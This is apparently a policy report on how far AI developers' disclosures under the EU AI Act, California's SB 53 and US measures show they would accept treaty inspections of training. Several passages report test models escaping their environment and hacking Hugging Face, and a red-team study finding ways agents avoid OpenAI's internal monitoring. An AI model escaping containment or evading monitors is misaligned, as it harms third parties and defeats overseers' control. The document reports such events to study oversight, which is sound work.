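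The removal of the audits matters more for a treaty than the other cuts. To check a company's conduct against its protocol, an auditor needs to see internal records and perhaps question staff, which would have been closer to an inspector's work than anything left in SB 53. But the removal is not good evidence that developers could not bear the exposure. Companies may have disliked the cost, or the risk that a plaintiff could use an adverse report in court. Some developers have also changed their attitude. By September 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI were promising to let third parties monitor them, according to Lost Coast Outpost.

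Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the bill passed, writing that its requirements would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other developers already followed. It later added that a legal duty stops companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as models become more capable or competition increases. A company that already publishes its safety tests also has a competitive interest in making its rivals do the same.

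OpenAI opposed the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In August 2025 it had asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they followed the EU's Code of Practice or had a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law has a much narrower provision, which lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard, but only for incident reporting. OpenAI objected to answering to several governments at once, but it would have accepted the European code, under which it would disclose far more about its models than under SB 53.

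### The first frameworks

Anthropic was the first major company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, two weeks before the law took effect. The framework covers cyberattacks, the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons named in the law, sabotage by AI systems, and loss of control. It sorts models into tiers by capability and describes how Anthropic protects model weights and responds to incidents.

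OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28, almost five months after the law took effect. The framework sets three risk tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. In the top tier for cyberattacks, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Harmful manipulation is a fourth category, but the framework sets no tiers for it because OpenAI considers its approach to that risk exploratory.

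OpenAI's framework contains no marked redactions, and it has little sensitive detail to redact. It does not name the tests OpenAI runs or the scores that would move a model up a tier, and it does not give training compute, data mixture or architecture. The security section lists encryption, access controls, staff screening and outside audits, which most large technology companies could also list. The document also serves as OpenAI's public summary under the EU's Code of Practice, so California's law seems to have added little to what OpenAI was already going to publish.

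Google and xAI had frameworks before SB 53 became law. Google's lists "critical capability levels", the capabilities a model must reach before extra safeguards apply. In August 2025 xAI set two numerical limits. Its models should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons, and lie in less than half the cases on a test of honesty. The second limit is loose enough to invite criticism, which may explain why few companies publish such numbers. But neither limit would help a competitor build xAI's model.

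Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a voluntary safety policy separate from the framework they wrote to comply with SB 53. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a statement of what best practice should be, and OpenAI describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking the framework it adopted to comply, so a company can promise more in its voluntary policy, and revise it, with less risk of a fine.

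### The complaint against OpenAI

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a risk tier for any of them. OpenAI had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework and rated Astra's cyber capabilities "critical", the highest level, but the Midas Project pointed out that the framework has no assessment for loss of control.

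OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it shares its findings in its system cards and frameworks. It has some room to argue this, because it wrote in its framework that it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it did not promise to publish the tier each model reaches. The complaint is also weak on harmful manipulation, because there are no tiers to publish for it.

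The case is stronger for loss of control. OpenAI's framework lists loss of control among the risks whose severity and probability the company currently estimates, and SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of the assessments it makes under its framework. OpenAI either made this assessment but did not summarise it under that heading, or did not make the assessment.

Trade secrecy doesn't explain the omission well, because a statement that a model is in tier 2 for loss of control would give a rival almost nothing to copy. But it could alarm customers, draw regulators' attention and become evidence in a lawsuit. Developers may be more reluctant to publish a damaging judgement about their own product than a technical fact about it, and a treaty inspector would probably meet the same reluctance.

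### Incidents that nobody had to report

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed the incident, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. According to Pho, California concluded that the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

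The law's wording makes this conclusion understandable. No one is known to have been hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. A developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to escape its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that breaks into another company's systems to complete its task doesn't clearly fit this description.

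A month later OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, which it had opposed. Constantin reports that OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for serious incidents, including conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise confidential information. OpenAI had already made its own incident public, so the change would have added little to its exposure, and it would have bound competitors that might have stayed silent. Even so, a leading developer was asking for a duty that applied before release, where SB 53 is weakest.

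California has not published how many frameworks, internal-use summaries or incident reports it has received. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report on incidents, but only with anonymised and aggregated information. If few companies file, even a total might identify one of them, so the report may be brief. The attorney general must report in the same way on what employees have disclosed. No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known.

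Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state would depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Midas Project's complaint fits this prediction, since an outside group found the alleged breach by comparing two public documents. Outsiders cannot use this method to check the confidential summaries.

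Newsom has since moved back towards the bill he vetoed. In 2026 he signed two laws that set standards for outside auditors, although neither requires developers to hire one. Even so, technology trade associations opposed one of the laws, SB 813, which creates independent verification organisations, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations for mandatory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and for wider incident reporting. The legislature would have to pass these proposals.

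### New York's version and the federal threat

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is the law most similar to SB 53. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 was stricter about secrecy. Developers could have redacted the safety protocols they published, but state officials could have requested a version with only the redactions that federal law required. Fines would have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The amended act is due to take effect in January 2027 and will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois has a similar law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds the same main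 elements in all three states: transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to one. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told officials to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. But an executive order cannot override a state law without an act of Congress or a court ruling, and SB 53 was still in force in November 2026, when Newsom announced the plans to extend it.

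CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the federal government as actively opposing state rules for frontier AI, even as states seem to be reaching a consensus on published safety frameworks. Developers mostly want one national rule, but they disagree on what states should be able to do in the meantime. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed that federal law should override state law only in narrow areas, such as the evaluation of covered models, and that states should keep full authority until Congress passes a strong law.

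xAI's appeal against California's training-data law may be a more immediate threat. If it leads to a broad ruling on compelled speech, developers could use that ruling to challenge SB 53's requirements to publish frameworks and transparency reports. The confidential reports would be harder to challenge on those grounds, because they require a company to write privately to a state agency, not to address the public.

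## June to December 2026: demands and offers beyond the standard forms

Developers know in advance what they have to report under the EU's forms and California's SB 53, and they largely decide how much to write. Governments began to ask for more in the second half of 2026. The EU sent developers its own questions, backed by fines, and the United States arranged to see the most capable models before their release. Developers also volunteered some information.

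### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties they enforce. *Article 91* of the AI Act lets the European Commission demand any documentation the Act requires a provider to keep, such as a completed Model Documentation Form, and anything else it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. Each request must set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for the answers.

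The Commission can also request information that its Scientific Panel needs. The panel has 60 independent AI experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A provider that answers such a request has to expect outside experts as well as officials to use the answer.

If the answers are insufficient, or the panel warns of a systemic risk, the AI Office can test the model itself, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets it appoint independent experts and request access through an API, the interface through which customers' software uses a model, or by other means, including source code. According to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, a draft of the detailed rules explicitly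 allowed access to the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it. The opening recital of the final regulation, published on EUR-Lex, refers to "further appropriate technical means and tools", which seems broad enough to cover weights. No demand for a developer's weights is publicly known. A developer's response to one would be better evidence of the exposure it can bear than anything it has written on a form.

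The European Commission can also require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict access to a model, or withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The 7 per cent maximum that Foo gives in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* applies to other breaches of the Act.

ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* shows that the Commission can fine a provider for failing to answer a request, for answering it misleadingly or for refusing access to a model, even if the provider has broken no other rule. Negligence is enough. In practice, silence might first bring a second letter. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes a procedure in which the Commission repeats an unanswered request before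 the company risks a fine.

A company that refused to answer and paid the penalty would reveal much more about its limits than one that answered, because its choice would show that keeping the information secret was worth at least the amount of the penalty.

### The requests of August 24

The Commission first used these powers on August 24, when the AI Office sent its first requests, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Euractiv reported the requests on August 26, after an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP report, says the Commission confirmed them on September 1.

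Reports differ on how many companies received which requests. Euractiv reported that the Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models about security and, separately, more than 30 companies about copyright. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) and AFP both gave "more than 30" as the number of companies that received requests of any kind. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Most likely, more than 30 companies received requests in total, most or all of them had to answer questions about copyright and transparency, and a smaller group also had to answer questions about safety. The Commission has not published the size of that group.

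Virkkunen told Euractiv that the safety questions were mainly about how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, including how they physically protect their infrastructure. The Commission also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

A full answer on theft would be very useful to a thief, because it would describe the defences around the weights and perhaps the gaps in them. A law-abiding competitor would gain much less, as it could not use the answer to build a better model. The questions on outside evaluators are less sensitive, since developers already describe some of the evaluators' work in their system cards.

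None of the public descriptions mentions training compute or parameter counts. Borak reports that the Commission asked how companies train their models, but this probably refers to training data and copyright. Mätzler writes that the AI Office expects providers to have drafted their technical documentation by now, so the Office may still have requested it. Outsiders cannot tell whether any regulator has read the figures that developers began recording in August 2025.

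Developers have a reason to cooperate early, because companies that had already talked to the Commission seem to have been more likely to avoid a formal demand. Virkkunen said that not every provider received the safety questions, because the AI Office had already been in close dialogue with some. The copyright questions went to developers that had not published a training-data summary or had ignored informal enquiries. Companies can also choose their words in an informal conversation without risking a fine for an incomplete answer. Developers may therefore disclose some of what they appear to volunteer in order to avoid more intrusive questions.

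The Commission did not name the recipients. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. Borak reports that the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia. It is not known whether the Asian companies included Chinese developers, whose answers would be especially relevant to a treaty between the United States and China.

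### Questions about the summer's incidents

In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models being tested had hacked other organisations. Commission officials then told Foo that both companies had informed them before going public and would send more information.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's summary of that article, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), says the AI Office sent both companies formal requests after judging the documents they had voluntarily disclosed insufficient. This is rare evidence of a gap between what developers volunteer and what a regulator thinks it needs. But the summary does not specify what was missing. The companies may have withheld something sensitive, or they may still have been investigating the incidents.

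Euronews may have been identifying two of the companies that received letters in August, rather than reporting new requests. Virkkunen said at a summit in Dublin that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use, as the August questions did.

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Office can ask about these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development, and the escapes happened before the models were on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the law "very clearly doesn't apply" to such work. A Commission official replied that the AI Office would not enforce the Act during testing but could act once a model escaped and affected the EU market.

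The Commission's position would let it investigate an unreleased model only after something had gone wrong. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but how early is uncertain if ordinary testing is exempt.

By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for further details. Uuk reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor. The number of incidents is not much of a trade secret, but it could embarrass a company and help someone suing it. Bot Mutiny reports that members of the Scientific Panel feared many incidents were going unreported, which gave them a reason to want the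 number.

No company's reply to the requests is public, and Bot Mutiny notes that the Euronews article included no response from OpenAI or Anthropic. The questions in November could mean that the companies had answered and the AI Office wanted more, or that their answers were poor. The civil society groups that wrote to EU leaders that month wanted the requests followed by evaluations, removal from the market and fines, so the Commission had apparently not yet taken those steps. It has not announced that either company broke the law.

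Bot Mutiny, citing Axios, reports that on October 14 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands about safety incidents. These demands work much like subpoenas and can require a company to hand over internal records that it would not put in a public report. Axios relied on one person familiar with the investigation, but the FTC had already confirmed that it was investigating both companies.

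### How access differs from facts

A government learns different things from using a model than from reading the developer's answers. With access, it can test the model's behaviour for itself, but it cannot determine the amount of training compute by questioning the model.

| What the government receives | What it can learn | What it still cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers | Whatever the developer states, which may include compute, data and security | Whether the answers are true |
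| Use of the model through an API | What the model can do and how its safeguards fail | Training compute, exact parameter count, data and methods |
| Weights and the code that runs them | Parameter count, architecture and how the model behaves when altered | Training compute, most of the data, and failed experiments |

Giving the government API access exposes a developer to relatively little risk if the model is about to go on sale, because customers will soon be able to ask it the same questions. The government gets access somewhat earlier, and perhaps to a version with fewer safeguards. The developer's main risk is that someone leaks information about the model's abilities or weaknesses before launch. Handing over the model's weights would be far more sensitive.

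OpenAI offered the EU access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for finding software vulnerabilities, before the AI Office could demand it. A Commission spokesman welcomed the offer on May 11, 2026 (Sharecast News, 2026). OpenAI also planned to give access to European businesses, governments and cyber authorities. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the Commission had not decided who would use the model. The candidates included the AI Office and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

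Anthropic was slower to offer access to Claude Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities had alarmed European officials. The Commission had held four or five meetings with the company by May 11. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Anthropic declined to discuss the model with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. The Commission's spokesman warned that the AI Office would obtain access, if needed, once its powers began in August. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Anthropic did offer ENISA access.

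The two companies' conduct suggests that developers can tolerate giving access to a finished model, at least to a friendly cybersecurity agency. Anthropic's conduct is weaker evidence of this, because the Commission was threatening to use its new powers. Neither offer is known to have included weights. The AI Office also has limited capacity to use what it receives, as just over 40 of its more than 140 staff work in its AI safety unit.

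### The American framework

The United States went further in June 2026, when Executive Order 14409 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement.

Thirty days is long enough for officials to test a model for dangerous capabilities and perhaps to ask for a delay. Training would usually be finished by then, so they could not influence it. Executive Order 14110 had required companies to report their plans, which gave officials earlier warning but no chance to test the model.

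The framework is less voluntary than its name suggests. Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concludes that the events of that summer produced a licensing system in practice. It reports that on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

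A developer that had watched Anthropic lose its best products for nearly three weeks could hardly treat the next request as optional. There is still a reasonable case for the official description, because the order creates no licence and a company may prefer showing officials a model in private to releasing it and facing a public dispute.

The public cannot judge how much exposure the framework involves, because its terms are unpublished. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, a November 2026 report by The Information, found that the administration was still refusing to disclose them. The Commerce Department published its proposed reporting rule for comment in 2024, but the administration did not have to do the same here, because the framework is voluntary and imposes no regulation. Secrecy may protect test methods or companies' information, but it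 also lets officials treat companies differently without explaining why.

Outsiders have not seen the terms, so they do not know whether officials use the models through an API or receive the weights, whether developers switch off safeguards for the tests, or which agencies see the results. A developer that accepts API access for years might still refuse to hand over weights even once. The framework shows that leading American developers will probably let their own government examine a model early, but it does not show how close an examination they would accept.

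### What developers volunteered

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also began to discuss limits on how capable AI should become, which required a way to measure capability. On November 30 OpenAI's leaders suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* tokens, it is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that came next, and the sum runs over the whole text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and a model that gave each one in two would have a perplexity of 2, so lower is better.

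Four days later Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate. A competitor that tested its own models on the same text could use the figures to estimate how far behind it was. Researchers have found that prediction error falls in a fairly regular way as developers use more compute and data, so the competitor could perhaps also estimate how much more training it would need to catch up. These estimates would be rough, because better data or methods can also lower perplexity.

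Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a limit based on it would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model more useful without making it better at predicting ordinary text. These objections apply to using perplexity as a limit, not to publishing it. Anthropic evidently judged that it could bear the exposure of publishing the numbers, although they do not show the compute, parameter count or data mixture behind a model.

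In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Regulators have usually promised to keep plans for future training runs confidential. Knowing only the month gives a rival little to copy, but the announcement does show that a developer can tolerate disclosing a run's timing when it chooses the moment and gains some credit for restraint.

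OpenAI accepted a more intrusive kind of exposure, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described in October 2026 in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. A researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. They had deep access and found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the tests began. OpenAI let outsiders see these weaknesses, and the public then learned about them, so embarrassment is not always an obstacle. But OpenAI could presumably have refused the tests without being fined.

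Both companies withheld much more when they found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on December 5, did not name the algorithms or disclose the methods. The Record reported that the United States had briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was valid. What a company tells one government in confidence may therefore soon reach that government's allies.

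## How far the record carries over to treaty inspectors

No treaty limits AI training yet, so nobody can say who its inspectors would be. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the United States opposes international rules of this kind, though the Commission intends to keep pursuing an agreement.

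It is easier to predict what inspectors would ask of developers, because Baker and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart, have worked out in some detail how inspectors could check compliance.

### What developers would declare

Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. Companies with projects of that size would declare which large clusters they own and, separately, what they run on them. The declaration of use would include the models, data and code, along with technical records such as intermediate results and how busy the chips were.

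Baker and colleagues consider declarations of ownership less sensitive, because they reveal how much computing a company has but not its models or methods. They think deterrence and physical protection could reduce the risk of an enemy using the declarations to pick targets. Some companies even advertise their hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, notes that Meta announced it was acquiring 350,000 H100 chips.

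Inspectors would have to confirm that the declared work took place as described and that it followed the treaty's rules. They would also have to confirm that the declared clusters ran no other large jobs and that nobody was hiding other clusters. A cheat would target whichever check was easiest to evade, so Baker and colleagues treat a verification scheme as roughly as strong as its weakest check.

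### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways, or "layers", of making these checks. Each could in principle be enough on its own, so if one failed, the checks could still be made with the others.

Three layers use equipment. AI chips could use built-in security features to sign a record of what they ran. Devices attached to the network could log a random sample of the data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work. Sensors could measure the chips' power use, while separate computers re-ran parts of the declared work to check whether it accounted for the power used.

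The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and spying by national intelligence agencies. They need little new technology. A large training run also involves many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. Those numbers could fall as AI takes over more of the research. Interviews also risk exposing a developer's secrets, because engineers know which experiments failed and why. Baker and colleagues would limit the questions to a narrow scope agreed in advance.

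### Testing secrets without reading them

Baker and colleagues suggest protecting declarations of use with Confidential Computing, a feature of some chips. The developer and the inspector first agree on a testing program that both can read. The developer encrypts its weights, data and code, the inspector encrypts the test questions, and the chip decrypts them only inside the agreed program. The chip then signs the test result to confirm which program produced it. If the program can output only "pass" or "fail", the inspector has almost no way to extract anything else.

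The UK AI Security Institute has tried a version of this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. But Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security features of this type in 2024. Hardware flaws are also hard to fix after manufacture. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100 chips would cost about $120 billion.

Another option is a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides help to guard. The inspector supplies and operates the machines, so the developer cannot rig them. The developer controls the room, blocks outside communication and checks people as they leave, so it can let a great deal of information in while letting very little out.

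An inspector could use such a cluster to check random stretches of a declared training run. For each stretch, the developer would provide the data, the code and the weights at its start. The cluster would repeat the training and compare the result with the weights the developer recorded at the end. A developer might be able to forge records that pass this comparison, so Baker and colleagues want further tests.

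Human inspectors can follow up a suspicious result, which a fixed program cannot do, but each answer they get reveals a little more. Baker and colleagues discuss limiting how much inspectors see, or physically isolating those who volunteer for the work. They also suggest that AI systems might eventually do the inspecting, since their memories can be wiped afterwards.

### Finding chips and accounting for their time

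Scher and Thiergart would follow chips from the factory rather than search for secret data centres. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, so a forbidden run might not need a large building that a satellite could spot. The supply chain for AI chips is narrow, so it is easier to watch.

Chips could report their own location instead of having inspectors count them on site. A chip would exchange signals with servers around the world, and the delays would show roughly where it was. This would reveal less than a visit, but anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location.

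To rule out a large training run, inspectors would first set aside facilities incapable of one. The other facilities would keep a register of what their chips did. If inspectors could verify enough entries, they could work out whether the unexplained chip time was sufficient for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting.

They also propose a method that needs no access to code. Inspectors would allow, say, 128 chips to communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. The slow connection could carry the text that users send and receive, but not the far larger volume of data that chips exchange during training. The group could serve customers but not contribute efficiently to a large training run.

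Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. A developer may therefore have to choose between letting inspectors into its buildings and letting them test its code and data. The disclosure record contains little evidence about either.

### Current disclosures and a treaty's needs

The table compares what developers disclose now with what inspectors would need for the checks in these two studies.

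| Fact | Disclosure today | Precision | Recipient | Does anyone check it? | What a treaty check would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | EU form, plus a notice for runs above 10^25 FLOP | Two significant figures, and within 30 per cent for the notice | AI Office, which must request the form | No known check | Logs of the chips' work and samples to re-run |
| Hardware and location | Chip-days in the EU form, and clusters in the US survey of 2024 | One significant figure in the form, unknown in the survey | AI Office on request, and the Commerce Department once | No known check | A count of chips at each site and continued monitoring |
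| Parameters | EU form | Two significant figures or broad ranges | AI Office and national authorities on request, and business customers | No known check | A confidential test of the declared model |
| Data | Public summary, and the amount in the EU form | Broad size bands in public, two significant figures in the form | Anyone for the summary, AI Office on request for the form | AI Office checks the summary against the template, not against the data | The data for each sampled stretch of training |
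| Methods | EU form | About 20 words on architecture and 400 on training | AI Office on request | No known check | The training code |
| Weights | No routine duty to hand them over, though some developers publish them | Exact where published | Anyone, for open models | Anyone can examine published weights | Saved copies from several points in training |
| Safety results | EU Model Reports, California summaries and system cards | Largely the developer's choice | AI Office, California or the public | Outside evaluators and governments test some models | Tests on the same model that the developer trained or released |

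Inspectors would need the data, code and weights only inside protected machines, but current rules do not require developers to routinely hand over the code or weights in any form.

Developers' disclosures lack detail, and they also go unchecked. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could make developers calculate their compute in two ways, from their hardware and from the model's size and data. For the 23 models in one comparison, the two results typically differed by a factor of about 1.4. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so Erben and colleagues would treat only a gap of more than ten times as evidence of a breach. They acknowledge that this would not catch fraud, and that the regulator or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware to verify the figures directly.

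Regulators could also ask the cloud companies that rent out chips, which already record how many chips each customer rented and for how long so that they can bill them. These records would give regulators an upper limit on the size of a training run without relying on the developer's word. But a developer could split a run between several cloud companies, or belong to the same group as its supplier. About 75 per cent of data centres are also outside Europe, so the EU would need help from other governments. Erben and colleagues therefore consider a voluntary arrangement, in which a developer asks its cloud company to confirm its figures. A developer that did this would provide much better evidence of how much exposure it tolerates than a completed form does.

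Erben and colleagues also list what a developer could send before a large run to support its estimate, including the number and type of chips, their expected utilisation, the size of the dataset and the planned completion date. The Commission asks for much less in its guidelines.

The civil society groups that wrote to EU leaders in November 2026 wanted the EU to verify evaluation results as well as compute. According to Uuk, the groups were The Future Society, CeSIA (a French AI safety group) and Pour Demain, and researchers including Stuart Russell joined their open letter. They also asked the EU to back Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI. The groups were campaigning for stricter enforcement, but their complaint about self-declaration by developers is sound, since no regulator is known to have checked a compute figure against a chip's records. If the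 EU did so, American developers would be showing hardware records to a foreign inspector, which is as close to a treaty inspection as existing law could come.

### The case for the inference

Since 2023 the leading American developers have told their own government about planned training runs, and most have agreed to record their compute for a foreign regulator. They also publish safety frameworks and keep releasing models. None is known to have left the European market over these duties or to have reported a loss from disclosing information to a regulator. If exposure were as dangerous as some of their warnings imply, at least one company would probably have a concrete example of harm by now.

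The record may also understate how much exposure developers can bear, because most disclosure duties are minimums, and a developer that tolerates the minimum might tolerate more if asked. The European Commission, for example, describes its template for training-data summaries as a "common minimal baseline".

A treaty could be less intrusive than current regulation in some respects. An inspector who only wanted to limit training compute would not need the names of websites, the developer's views on harmful manipulation or a list of its safety staff's concerns. Cameras and power meters reveal little about how a model works. Erben and colleagues think third parties such as cloud companies could verify compute without seeing proprietary information.

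Developers' existing disclosures to regulators give reasonable grounds to expect that they would accept some inspection. The argument is most convincing for hardware, where current disclosures come closest to what an inspector would need and the information is least useful to competitors. Five objections limit how far the argument can be extended.

### Developers had little choice

A company that discloses something under threat of a fine may suffer considerable harm from doing so. If its worldwide turnover were €20 billion a year, the maximum fine of 3 per cent would be €600 million. If the company were certain to pay that much for refusing, and expected no other consequences, its compliance would show only that it expected exposure to cost no more than €600 million. It would comply whether it expected to lose €5 million or €500 million.

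In practice a company cannot be sure that it will be punished, or that a fine is the worst that can happen. Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) describes the threat behind the AI Act as "massive fines or even bans". For a company that weighs costs by their probability, compliance implies:

perceived cost of exposure ≤ *p* × (*F* + *r* × *M*)

*p* is the chance that the Commission detects a refusal and punishes it, and *F* is the fine. *r* is the chance that the punishment includes exclusion from the EU market, and *M* is the profit the company would lose as a result. If a quarter of the company's turnover comes from the EU and 40 per cent of that is profit, a year's exclusion would cost it €2 billion.

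If the company sees a 10 per cent chance of the maximum fine and no chance of exclusion, the limit falls from €600 million to €60 million. If it sees the same chance of a fine but thinks one punishment in four would include a year's exclusion, the limit is €110 million. If it regards both the fine and the exclusion as certain, the limit is €2.6 billion. The highest of these limits is more than forty times the lowest, and outsiders do not know which assumptions a company would make.

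There is reason to think that companies consider punishment fairly unlikely. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff just before the Commission's powers began. CeSIA's *Attachez vos ceintures* describes fines as a last resort and asks whether the Commission will use its powers at all.

When punishment is unlikely, honest compliance sets a tighter limit on how burdensome exposure can be, because the company is accepting exposure it could probably have avoided. But it is also harder to know that the compliance is honest. The Commission will certainly notice if a company ignores its letter, but it may never notice if the company answers with a false number.

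When a company withholds something, the same calculation gives a minimum value for keeping it private. If a company of this size left the list of scraped websites out of its training-data summary and expected a 10 per cent chance of the maximum fine, keeping the list private must have been worth at least €60 million to it. If it expected the AI Office to accept a vague answer, that minimum could be close to zero.

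One reply is that a treaty would be compulsory too. Baker and colleagues expect governments to constrain the companies on their territory as part of a treaty, and a government that can close a data centre can threaten them with more than a 3 per cent fine. Developers' behaviour under compulsion is therefore the right evidence for predicting whether they would obey. It is much weaker evidence that obeying would do them little harm, which governments would want to know before they signed.

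### The readers were friendly

Developers have mostly reported to governments that wanted them to succeed, or at least had no AI industry that could easily exploit their secrets. But under a treaty between the United States and China, an American developer that trusts the AI Office might still refuse to let a Chinese official test its model, and a Chinese developer would have the same concern about an American official.

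However, the record includes some disclosure to rivals, because anyone can read what a developer publishes. Chinese laboratories can study OpenAI's safety framework and Anthropic's training-data summaries, and American ones can study the summaries from ByteDance and DeepSeek. Developers evidently tolerate this, but these documents contain the least sensitive facts in the table, and developers wrote them knowing that competitors would read them.

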